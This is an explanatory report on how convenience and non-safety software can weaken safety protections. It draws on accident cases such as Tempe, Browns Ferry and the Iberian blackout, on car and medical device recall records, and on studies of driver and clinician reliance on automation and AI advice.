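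Uber's software contained a second trade-off, between a smooth ride and prompt braking. When it recognised an emergency, it waited one second before braking, because false alarms would otherwise have caused frequent, needless hard stops. In Tempe it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up most of the time left for braking. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in one second.

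The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. Uber had no formal safety plan for the test programme and no dedicated safety staff. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, which is short compared with the long, uneventful stretches that complacency researchers usually study.

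After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo so that the factory braking could stay on during automated driving, so the interference could be resolved without removing that protection. A review for freedom from interference would have approved the original arrangement, because nothing can interfere with a function that is switched off. Engineers would have seen the problem only by listing the protections against hitting a pedestrian before and after the factory braking was turned off.

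### Network traffic at Browns Ferry

In a boiling water reactor, recirculation pumps push water through the core, and their speed helps set the reactor's power output. At Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, electronic drives controlled the speed of two such pumps. Regulators classed these controls as non-safety-related. The controls shared a computer network with other plant equipment, including the controller of a water purification unit, and none of these systems used AI.

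On 19 August 2006 both pumps stopped, and the operators shut the reactor down manually. OODA Loop quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that the drive controllers had stopped responding and that the purification controller had failed at the same moment. The Commission warned all operators of power reactors about such failures in *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007).

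The plant's owner concluded that excessive network traffic had made the drive controllers malfunction. According to the passages quoted by Peterson, an industrial security specialist, the owner could not establish where the traffic came from. The purification controller might have flooded the network as it failed, or traffic from elsewhere might have disabled all three controllers. In either case, equipment with no role in controlling the reactor's power could affect equipment that helped control it, through a cable they did not need to share.

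The controllers of the two pumps failed together through a common cause, although the pumps looked like separate items. In IEC 61508 terms, the non-safety controls placed a demand on the shutdown function. That function worked because its equipment did not depend on the plant network. The operators also had an unmistakable symptom and a procedure that required them to shut down.

This is the clearest success for separation among the seven events. The non-safety software failed badly and the result was lost production.

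### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply within about 90 seconds. A 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to many interacting factors rather than a single cause, as summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The equipment at issue was conventional, and several of the controls involved were working as their rules required.

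The explanation depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power has to be balanced locally because it does not travel well over long distances.

Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of useful power. If the plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, the grid loses about 100 megavars of absorption, and the voltage rises. The plants could have adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage instead, as larger renewable plants in Portugal did.

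The trouble began with two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the blackout. Grid operators damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage, but it was still within its limits at 12:32.

Over the next 48 seconds, the output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 megawatts. Voltages rose, and at 12:32:57 protection equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, removing 355 megawatts of generation. Two more groups of disconnections removed 727 and 928 megawatts in the following 21 seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage further. Bialek notes that plants were disconnecting while the transmission voltage was still below Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts, in some cases because their owners had set the protection too low.

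Some equipment that could have helped was not in use because operators had to connect it by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, shows that they had connected about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, and had no time to connect the rest.

As generation disappeared, the frequency dropped, and an automatic safety function disconnected customers to restore the balance. The function worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, and the problem here was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers unloaded the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that the grid would have collapsed even if the function had been blocked. The protection on the lines to France contained the harm by separating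 Spain at 12:33:21, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

It is less clear whether the electricity market played a part. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an analysis of the panel's final report, lists "schedule changes driving fast power ramps" among the interacting weaknesses. According to ENTSO-E's slides, rapid changes in the set-points of plants with a fixed power factor change the voltage rapidly, sometimes about as fast as switching equipment on or off. But the slides do not attribute the set-point changes to market schedules, and Bialek gives no market cause for the drop of 500 megawatts.

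The research institute EPRI observes that schedule changes at the top of the hour have contributed to oscillations in the past. The loss of output at 12:32 is a different problem, because it came after the oscillations had subsided. The evidence therefore supports fast changes in output as a contributor, but does not show how many of them came from plants following a schedule or a price.

WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that it could not determine why some plants had disconnected because their owners had no fault recordings. An optimiser that moved a plant's output would be just as hard to identify if nobody had kept a record of its commands.

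Optimising software can play the same role as the schedule in this account. A program that cuts a solar plant's output when the price falls would be working correctly for its owner, and one plant would hardly affect the voltage. But many plants responding to the same price could change the voltage within seconds, much like the chargers that start together at midnight. Spain has since begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, which would make the voltage around a plant depend less on commercial decisions about its output.

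### How the mechanisms compare

The table gives the main mechanism in each case, although several cases involved more than one.

| Event | Software and its status | Main mechanism | What the protection did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Autothrottle, not needed for flight | Shared data: the autothrottle used a faulty altimeter's reading | The stall warning worked but came too late |
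| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS, failure rated "Major" | Wrong assumption about people | Cut-out switches depended on the pilots' diagnosis |
| 2003 blackout | Alarm program, no safety grade | Lost information | Relays saved equipment but spread the outage |
| Cambrian Coast line | Speed restriction data, intended for SIL 4 | Lost information | The check shared a fault with the upload |
| Tempe | Uber's experimental AI driving system | Removed barrier | Factory braking was off |
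| Browns Ferry 3 | Pump controls, non-safety-related | Added demand | The shutdown worked |
| Iberian blackout | Plant controls at a fixed power factor | Added demand | Load shedding failed, but disconnection protected France |

Separation contained the harm at Browns Ferry and at the French border. In both cases, the protection could act without the software or equipment that had caused the trouble, and acting led to a known safe condition. Separate hardware was less useful in Amsterdam, because the aircraft was already too low and slow when the independent stall warning activated. In Tempe, a very crude form of separation was part of the cause.

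People were the last protection in most of these events, and how well they responded depended on the information they had. The operators at Browns Ferry knew that both pumps had stopped. The operators in Ohio saw no sign of trouble on their screens, and the Lion Air pilots had too many warnings, some of them false. A hazard analysis that credits "operator action" without describing the information available at the time would have missed these differences.

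These seven events are well known because software played a part in them, so they can't be used to estimate how often such software contributes to accidents. The selection also leaves out the many plants and aircraft where the same kind of software has run for decades without hurting anyone.

Accident files can also understate the problem because they mostly omit failures from which people recovered. The Turkish Airlines aircraft had the same altimeter fault on two of its previous eight landings, but the pilots took over the thrust and landed safely both times. The Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault on the flight before the crash. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit suggested using the cut-out switches, and the aircraft reached Jakarta. Vehicle recalls and incident reports cover more failures of this kind.

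## Vehicle and medical recalls, and incident records

Recall filings describe many faults that manufacturers found before anyone was badly hurt. A company that recalls a vehicle in the United States must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. The report gives the number of vehicles, the company's own account of the fault and the risk, and a chronology of how the fault came to light. Tesla in 2021 and the maker of Jeep in 2025 both reported faults that began in display or connectivity equipment, not in AI software, and affected functions that drivers need for safety.

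### Tesla's worn-out touchscreen memory

The computer behind the central touchscreen in older Tesla cars stored its data on an 8-gigabyte flash memory chip. Such chips wear out as data is erased and rewritten, and this one was rated for 3,000 erase-and-rewrite cycles. At a typical 1.4 cycles a day, it would last just under six years, while the average car on US roads was about 12 years old.

When the chip wore out, the screen went black. In a letter asking Tesla for a recall, NHTSA (2021) said drivers also lost the reversing camera image and could lose the defrosting controls, the turn signal sounds and the alerts from Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) adds the exterior turn signal lights to the list.

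The chip lasted about as long as it was rated to, and the display wore it out by writing data to it in normal use. Tesla (2021) told the regulator that the wear depended heavily on how actively the driver used the screen, so heavy use could make the camera stop working sooner. Engineers who tested a new car for freedom from interference might have found nothing wrong, because the shared chip took years to wear out.

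NHTSA opened its investigation in June 2020 and widened it in November to 158,716 cars. By July 2020 the display computer had failed in 14.2% to 17.3% of the cars from model years 2012 to 2015, and in 1.9% to 4.1% of those from 2016 to 2018. NHTSA attributed this difference mainly to time in service. Its *ODI Resume* (2020) gives rates above 30% for some months of production. Tesla confirmed that every unit would eventually fail, and expected replacements to peak in early 2022 and be nearly complete in 2028.

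Tesla denied that this was a safety defect. It argued that the law does not treat brakes or tyres as defective just because they wear out, and that the chip met the industry norm. It also argued that the risk was not unreasonable because drivers could look over their shoulders, use their mirrors and clear the windscreen by hand. It knew of no accidents or injuries, but conceded that some of the consequences "may be related to safety". NHTSA considered five or six years too short for a part that provides safety functions.

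The comparison with brakes is weak in one respect, because drivers expect brake pads to wear and mechanics check them, but few owners would have known that their camera depended on a memory chip. Tesla partly dealt with this by adding an alert that appears one to six months before the chip wears out.

On 27 January 2021 Tesla nevertheless agreed to recall 134,951 cars and replace the chip with a 64-gigabyte one. The recall excluded cars that already had a newer computer. *Tesla Will Recall 134,000 Vehicles Affected by Inevitable eMMC Failure*, a forum post, quotes NHTSA's response that Tesla's denial of a safety risk had "no force or effect" on its duty to complete the recall. Tesla's *Recall Annual Report 21V035* (2026) reports that the company had repaired 117,716 of the cars.

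Tesla had already sent out software updates to deal with the chip wearing out. They kept the camera and turn signals working after it did, and started the defroster automatically on later drives. About 88% of the cars had the updates by the time of the recall. NHTSA tentatively considered the updates insufficient, but the updates suggest that the camera and defroster did not need to depend so completely on this chip. Separating these functions better at the design stage could have prevented much of the problem.

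US rules began to phase in reversing cameras in May 2016 and required them in all new cars from May 2018, two months after Tesla built the last of the recalled vehicles. The rules did not require a camera in the oldest recalled vehicles, but NHTSA treated the later standard as a sign that the camera mattered to safety, and Tesla accepted that a standard could indicate this.

### A Jeep update that cut drive power

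On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent a software update to some Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Owners soon reported sudden losses of power while driving. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* described the software as an infotainment update. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) from FCA US, the Stellantis company that makes Jeeps, more specifically names the component involved as the software of the telematics box module, which handles the car's outside connections.

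After the update, incomplete communication between this box and the hybrid control processor could make the processor reset. If that happened while the car was moving, the car could lose drive power without warning. According to The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update*, the link supports remote start from a phone, navigation that accounts for the remaining electric range, and reports on the vehicle's condition. These conveniences connect the box to a processor that the car needs in order to keep moving.

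FCA US left the cause field blank and did not explain why incomplete communication led to a reset. If the processor had been able to ignore a missing or damaged message from the box, the car would probably have kept its power. The update may therefore have exposed a weakness in the propulsion software as well.

The recall covered 24,238 vehicles in the United States and about 1,707 in Canada that may have received the update. Far fewer may have lost power. By 15 October FCA US had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might relate to the problem, and NHTSA had told the company of more than 200 complaints. Some of these probably concern the same cars. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries. It made an interim correction through what it called its "backend policy", but told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that the final remedy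 was not yet available.

Jeep had updated the same type of module earlier that year for minor purposes. Jeep's *Global Telematics Box Module (TBM) Firmware Over The Air (FOTA) Update* (2025) enabled a cabin ventilation feature in May, and its *Global Telematics Box Module Over The Air Update* (2025) dealt with error messages about Wi-Fi and antennas in June. The recall report does not link either update to the October failure. An engineer who judged such updates by their purpose would have little reason to test whether they affected the propulsion system.

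### Recalls filed under the function that was lost

NHTSA assigns each recall to one or more component categories. It filed the Tesla recall under turn signals, the defrosting system, and software for preventing accidents while reversing. NHTSA (2025) filed the Jeep recall under the software of the hybrid power control unit. These categories show what owners might lose, but they do not identify the touchscreen or the telematics box as the source of the fault. A researcher who used them to count recalls that began in entertainment or connectivity equipment would miss both cases. The Tesla recall would also count as a software fault, although it began with a worn-out chip.

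The letter to Tesla cites 31 earlier recalls in which drivers lost the camera, defrosting, turn signals or warnings. Tesla attributed nine of the 17 that involved defects, rather than breaches of a standard, to software errors. NHTSA had picked the examples to support its case, so this proportion is weak evidence about recalls in general. Some of the cited recalls do resemble the Tesla fault, though. In one group of Maseratis, the entertainment unit could enter a protective mode in freezing weather and disable the reversing camera.

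In the BMW and Nissan recalls on the list, drivers could adjust the display settings until the camera image was no longer visible, even if no part had failed. NHTSA recorded these as breaches of the camera standard. Recall records can therefore include functions that raise risk while working as designed, if a rule specifies the result they must produce. There may be no comparable rule for an optimiser that makes a protective system act more often.

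*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) lists software recalls from 2014 to 2018. In one, a fault in the connectivity module of 16,582 Volvos could give emergency services the wrong location after a crash. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles because hackers could use the radio unit to control other vehicle systems. But in a recall of 990,000 Nissans, the fault was in a safety function itself, the system that determines whether a seat's occupant needs an airbag. The list gives examples but not the total number of recalls, so it cannot show which kind of fault is more common.

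The survey also notes that, apart from warranty obligations, no regulations require manufacturers to fix problems in non-safety operations. A fault in a comfort function therefore normally enters the recall records only after someone decides that it affects safety.

### Counting software recalls of medical devices

Medical recall records are easier to count because each one normally includes a cause. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) examined devices that the FDA had cleared as similar to products already on the market. They compared 162 recalls from a group of 878 AI devices authorised between 1997 and March 2024 with 43,100 recalls of devices without AI.

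Researchers looking for software-related recalls searched device names, product descriptions and reasons for recall for the word "software". They found 9,639 recalls, but only 3,715 had a software problem as the recorded cause. The others mentioned software but gave another cause, such as a faulty component. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* used a similar search, then checked whether the fault was in the software itself or only in the labelling.

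*Evidence-based clinical engineering* summarises work by Alemzadeh and colleagues, who classed 1,210 of 5,294 recalls as computer-related. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them (5.8%) a total of 113 times.

| Recalls studied | What counted as software | Share of recalls |
|---|---|---|
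| 5,294 from 2006 to 2011 (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | Any computer-related recall | 23% |
| 43,100 of devices without AI (Chen and colleagues) | The word "software" in the record | 22% |
| The same 43,100 | A software problem as the recorded cause | 9% |
| 162 of AI devices (Chen and colleagues) | A software problem as the recorded cause | 46% |
| 113 of AI devices (*Benefit-Risk Reporting*) | A software issue as the reason for recall | 75% |

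The last two rows describe the same kind of device, but their shares differ widely. One likely reason is that manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the 162 recalls in Chen and colleagues' sample. Excluding those recalls raises the share with a software cause from 46% to 60%. All the AI devices contain software and many conventional devices contain none, so the higher shares for AI devices don't show that AI makes software less reliable.

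None of these counts separates safety functions from administrative or convenience functions. The causes in Chen and colleagues' data describe where the mistake arose, such as in software design or manufacturing, not what the function did for the patient. The AI device recalls in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* involve wrong doses of medicine, but also scans that the software lost or sent to several patients. Storing and sending scans is clerical work, but losing one can delay a diagnosis.

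### Administrative software outside the recall system

Some administrative software never appears in these figures because US law does not treat it as a medical device. The FDA lists five kinds of excluded functions: administrative support, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, transferring or displaying data, and limited support for clinical decisions. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, gives appointment schedules and billing as examples of administrative support. If a hospital's AI scheduler repeatedly postponed urgent scans, patients could be harmed without any device recall.

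Congress requires a public report every two years on the health risks and benefits of these functions, including their effect on patient safety. The December 2024 report covers both positive and negative effects, and Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) describes a call for evidence for the next one, with a deadline of 13 August 2026. The reports draw on information available to the government, so they can describe ways administrative software causes harm but cannot give a full count of cases.

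### Incidents in the news and in *Out of Control*

Incident databases also include products that were never recalled. *FAIL: Analyzing Software Failures from the News Using LLMs* (*FAIL*, 2024) describes a database of software failures, built by using large language models to analyse news reports. About 15% of the failures occurred in systems that interact with physical equipment. Software contributed to 87% of all the failures and hardware to 50%, so many had both causes.

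News reports often contain too little technical detail for reliable classification. In one of the database's examples, a software update led to unauthorised withdrawals from people's bank accounts. The database classes the cause as software alone, with no reports of hardware problems, but elsewhere lists the processing unit as a possible factor. Journalists are also more likely to report a failure that affects many people than one that a technician quickly fixes.

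An older study avoided some of these problems by using a small number of industrial incidents. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains why control systems fail and includes an analysis of incidents from its first edition in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results for 34 incidents, which the HSE sorted by the stage at which the main mistake occurred.

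| Stage of the main mistake | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The two car recalls fit this scheme fairly well. Tesla's engineers made a mistake in specification or design by choosing a memory chip that would wear out long before the car. Jeep's fault came from a change to cars already in use. Chen and colleagues attributed only 7% of the AI medical device recalls to changes, but their category also includes changes to labels and suppliers, so the figures are not directly comparable.

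The HSE's percentages are also imprecise. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share attributed to specification could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 62%. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it shows which mistakes to look for first but not how often control systems fail.

### What rate the records support

The Tesla records allow a rough estimate of how often a failed display led to a crash. After removing duplicate vehicles, NHTSA counted 12,588 cars with relevant complaints, field reports or replacements of the display computer, and none had a known crash. If each car represents a separate failure and owners reported every resulting crash, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 4,000 failures caused one. The second assumption is doubtful, because a driver who hits something while reversing may not connect the crash to a failed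 memory chip.

For the Jeep fault, the same calculation with the company's 235 records gives a limit of only about 1 in 80. Even if losing power on a motorway were fifty times as likely to cause a crash as losing a reversing camera, both files might still show no crashes.

Reporting also varies with the type of failure. By November 2020, NHTSA had directly received 537 complaints about the Tesla displays, while Tesla had 14,922 complaints, field reports and repair claims. A researcher who had only the regulator's complaints would have seen about 3% of the reports. The Jeep fault led to more than 200 complaints to the regulator within days but no warranty claims, so a search of warranty data would have missed it.

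Dividing recalls by the number of authorised devices does not solve the problem. In Chen and colleagues' data, there were 26 recalls per 100 devices without AI and 18 per 100 devices with it. The lower rate does not show that AI devices are safer, because many are recent and have had less time to go wrong. For software-related devices, the same calculation gives 314 recalls per 100 devices, perhaps because the researchers identified the devices and the recalls in different ways.

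*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* used a better design, following devices authorised from 2008 to 2017 until the end of 2019 and counting several recalls of a device on the same day as one. *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization* counts the devices with software that the FDA cleared each year. Combining the two approaches could give a recall rate for software devices, but one device may contain both an alarm and an appointment reminder, and the rate would not show which of them led to a recall.

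The records therefore show that faults in convenience equipment can disable safety functions, but not how often this happens. If investigators traced 20 recalls a year to such equipment, the annual rate would be 2% if 1,000 functions were in use and 0.02% if 100,000 were. To calculate the actual rate, regulators would need to know how many functions manufacturers had originally classed as non-safety and how long each had been in service. Recall reports would also have to give the original class of the function in which the fault began.

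## How people come to depend on assistive functions

Recall records are based on defects, so they leave out assistants that work so well that people stop checking them. A car that nearly always keeps to its lane has no fault to report, but its driver may be looking at a phone when it fails to detect a stopped lorry. The assistant then affects safety, even though its code and stated purpose have not changed since the driver bought the car.

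### How reliance changes the risk

Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of every 100 polyps, and the hospital adds an AI program that marks 90 of every 100 on the screen. Reliance might then develop like this:

1. The doctor searches as carefully as before. If the doctor's misses are unrelated to the program's, the two together miss only 2 polyps in 100.
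2. Because the program is usually right, the doctor gradually searches less and finds only 2 of the 10 polyps that the program misses. Together they miss 8 in 100.
3. One day the program is unavailable. The doctor has lost the habit of searching thoroughly and misses 30 in 100.

A doctor who never had the program would miss 20 polyps in 100, so patients at the second stage are better off than before the purchase, while those at the third are worse off. On these figures, the hospital's doctors miss fewer polyps overall than before if the program is available for more than about 45% of examinations. But reliance has made an outage more dangerous, because a doctor working without the program now misses 30 polyps in 100, up from 20 when it was new.

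Several different changes can make people dependent in this way:

- Complacency means that people monitor less because the assistant rarely fails. They could still do the task if they paid attention.
- People accept wrong advice when they examine a case but let the assistant overrule a judgement that was correct.
- Loss of skill means that people do the task worse even when they try.
- Managers may also remove staff or procedures, such as a second reader or a manual inspection, because the assistant makes them look unnecessary.

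A company can require a safety review before removing staff because somebody makes that decision on a particular date, whereas people become complacent without deciding to. However, experiments on reliance usually keep staffing fixed, so they provide little evidence about how often managers remove a check that later turns out to matter.

### Attention in partly automated cars

Partial automation steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90 cars to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each and filmed them. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They measured how much of the time drivers were using their eyes and hands for something else, such as using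 a phone, adjusting the car's controls or eating.

Volvo dealers updated the car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, twice during the project, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent distracted.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
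|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 drivers, before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B: 10 drivers, after one update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C: 9 drivers, after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, their distraction with it had more than tripled, which is consistent with growing trust. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. These drivers had the newest software, but the researchers had also recruited them differently and told them more about the system's benefits, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

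The percentages for groups A and B come from very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour and group B for about 36 minutes. The odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 4.4 in group B (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.8), but the increase in group A was not statistically significant. Drivers also chose when to turn the system on, and they may have preferred easy stretches of road, where they would have been more willing to do other things even without it.

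More driving data would help, and some is appearing. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) studied everyday driving and also concluded that drivers tend to shift their attention away from the road when partial automation is on.

Car makers try to prevent this with attention reminders, but drivers can learn to respond to a reminder without paying more attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study of 14 people who had never used partial automation before. They drove a Tesla whose Autopilot judged their attention from the turning force on the steering wheel. In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles.

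Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the reminders, because they had learned how quickly they needed to respond. An engineer who looked only at the escalations would have wrongly concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive. There were only 72 escalations, so the 64% is a rough figure, but the cameras confirmed the change in behaviour.

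Better design may help drivers stay attentive. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, one Lexus system began audible and visual alerts four seconds after the test driver looked away and let go of the wheel. Seven other systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 108 km/h to travel 450 metres. A survey of 1,260 owners in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that letting drivers adjust the steering without switching the system off may also help.

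### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Distraction should cause more crashes unless the automation prevents enough others to offset them. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president, David Harkey, called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

The Nissan Rogue was an apparent exception. Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings hit the vehicle in front 49% less often than Rogues without crash avoidance features, and those that also had partial automation did so 62% less often. Good headlights may explain much of the difference, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them and the differences were greatest in the dark. The apparent benefit was also just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation. In BMWs, partial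 automation had no significant effect on crashes in which the car left its lane.

These cars were between five and eleven years old at the time of the study. A newer and much larger analysis, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), gives a similar result for lane centring, the part of partial automation that steers. PARTS is a partnership between car makers and the US road safety regulator. Its analysts matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. They compared the crashes each feature should prevent with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which the feature should not affect.

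| Equipment | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Lane warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| The same, plus lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Emergency braking, which was built for safety, clearly improved it by preventing crashes. It acts only when a crash is close, so drivers have little chance to come to rely on it and pay less attention. Adding lane centring, which works continuously and is sold mainly for convenience, made no measurable difference to safety. These results fit well with the traditional classification of functions as safety-relevant or merely optimising.

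But an average effect near zero does not show that reliance is harmless. Neither IIHS nor PARTS knew whether the system was on at the time of a crash. Suppose drivers use lane centring for 10% of their driving and are 30% more likely to crash during that time. Their total number of crashes would rise by only 3%, which is about the margin of error in the PARTS estimate. This effect would also fall outside the European Commission's draft guidelines, which cover only the risk that lane assistance steers unexpectedly.

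Experts are more worried than these data alone would justify. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey in which they ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features as bigger risks than mechanical problems. The survey measures opinion, but respondents may know of near misses that never appear in police reports.

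### Accepting wrong advice

A doctor who is paying full attention can still give up a correct diagnosis because an AI system disagrees. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Recommendations from AI models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 73% to about 62%. Visual explanations of the AI's recommendations did not eliminate the effect, according to the review of such trials in *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions.

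Doctors can also ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. So a hospital cannot simply tell doctors to be more sceptical, because they would also reject more correct advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often physicians rejected correct advice from a language model and how often they accepted wrong advice. Its 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and with the model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each one supported the model's answer. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, a supporting source raised the physician's chance of switching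 answers from 34% to 77%. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, a supporting source lowered the chance of resisting the model's advice from 92% to 35%.

The researchers did not randomly assign the supporting sources, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to accept its source. The drop is still large enough to make it risky to treat citations as a safeguard, because human checks need to catch wrong answers that come with plausible sources.

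The physicians did much better with the model overall, so the study gives good reason to use it. But the model can also make different doctors' mistakes more alike. If a hospital relies on a second doctor to catch the first one's errors and both consult the same model, one wrong answer can mislead both. This common cause failure makes the second opinion less protective than it seems.

### Unassisted colonoscopy after AI

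The best-known evidence that AI may erode a professional skill comes from four Polish clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors before and after the clinics introduced a program that marks possible polyps. After its introduction, the clinics used the program on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

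The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one fifth of the original rate.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, although other differences between the patients may have remained.

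The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. These falls could reflect regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, though advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which was also below the original 28.4%. A change in patients could have lowered both later rates, but so could a decline in the doctors' searching that the program only partly made up for. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it does not show which explanation is right.

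If AI did cause the drop, complacency seems a better explanation than lost skill. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so they were still practising. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI may become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when a polyp detector was on.

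A later Norwegian study did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

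| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once the AI was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. However, the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland. Doctors may also improve or decline over time for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of the less experienced ones did very few examinations in the last phase.

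Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of attention may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI. This would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI, but less so for one that uses it every day and has an occasional outage.

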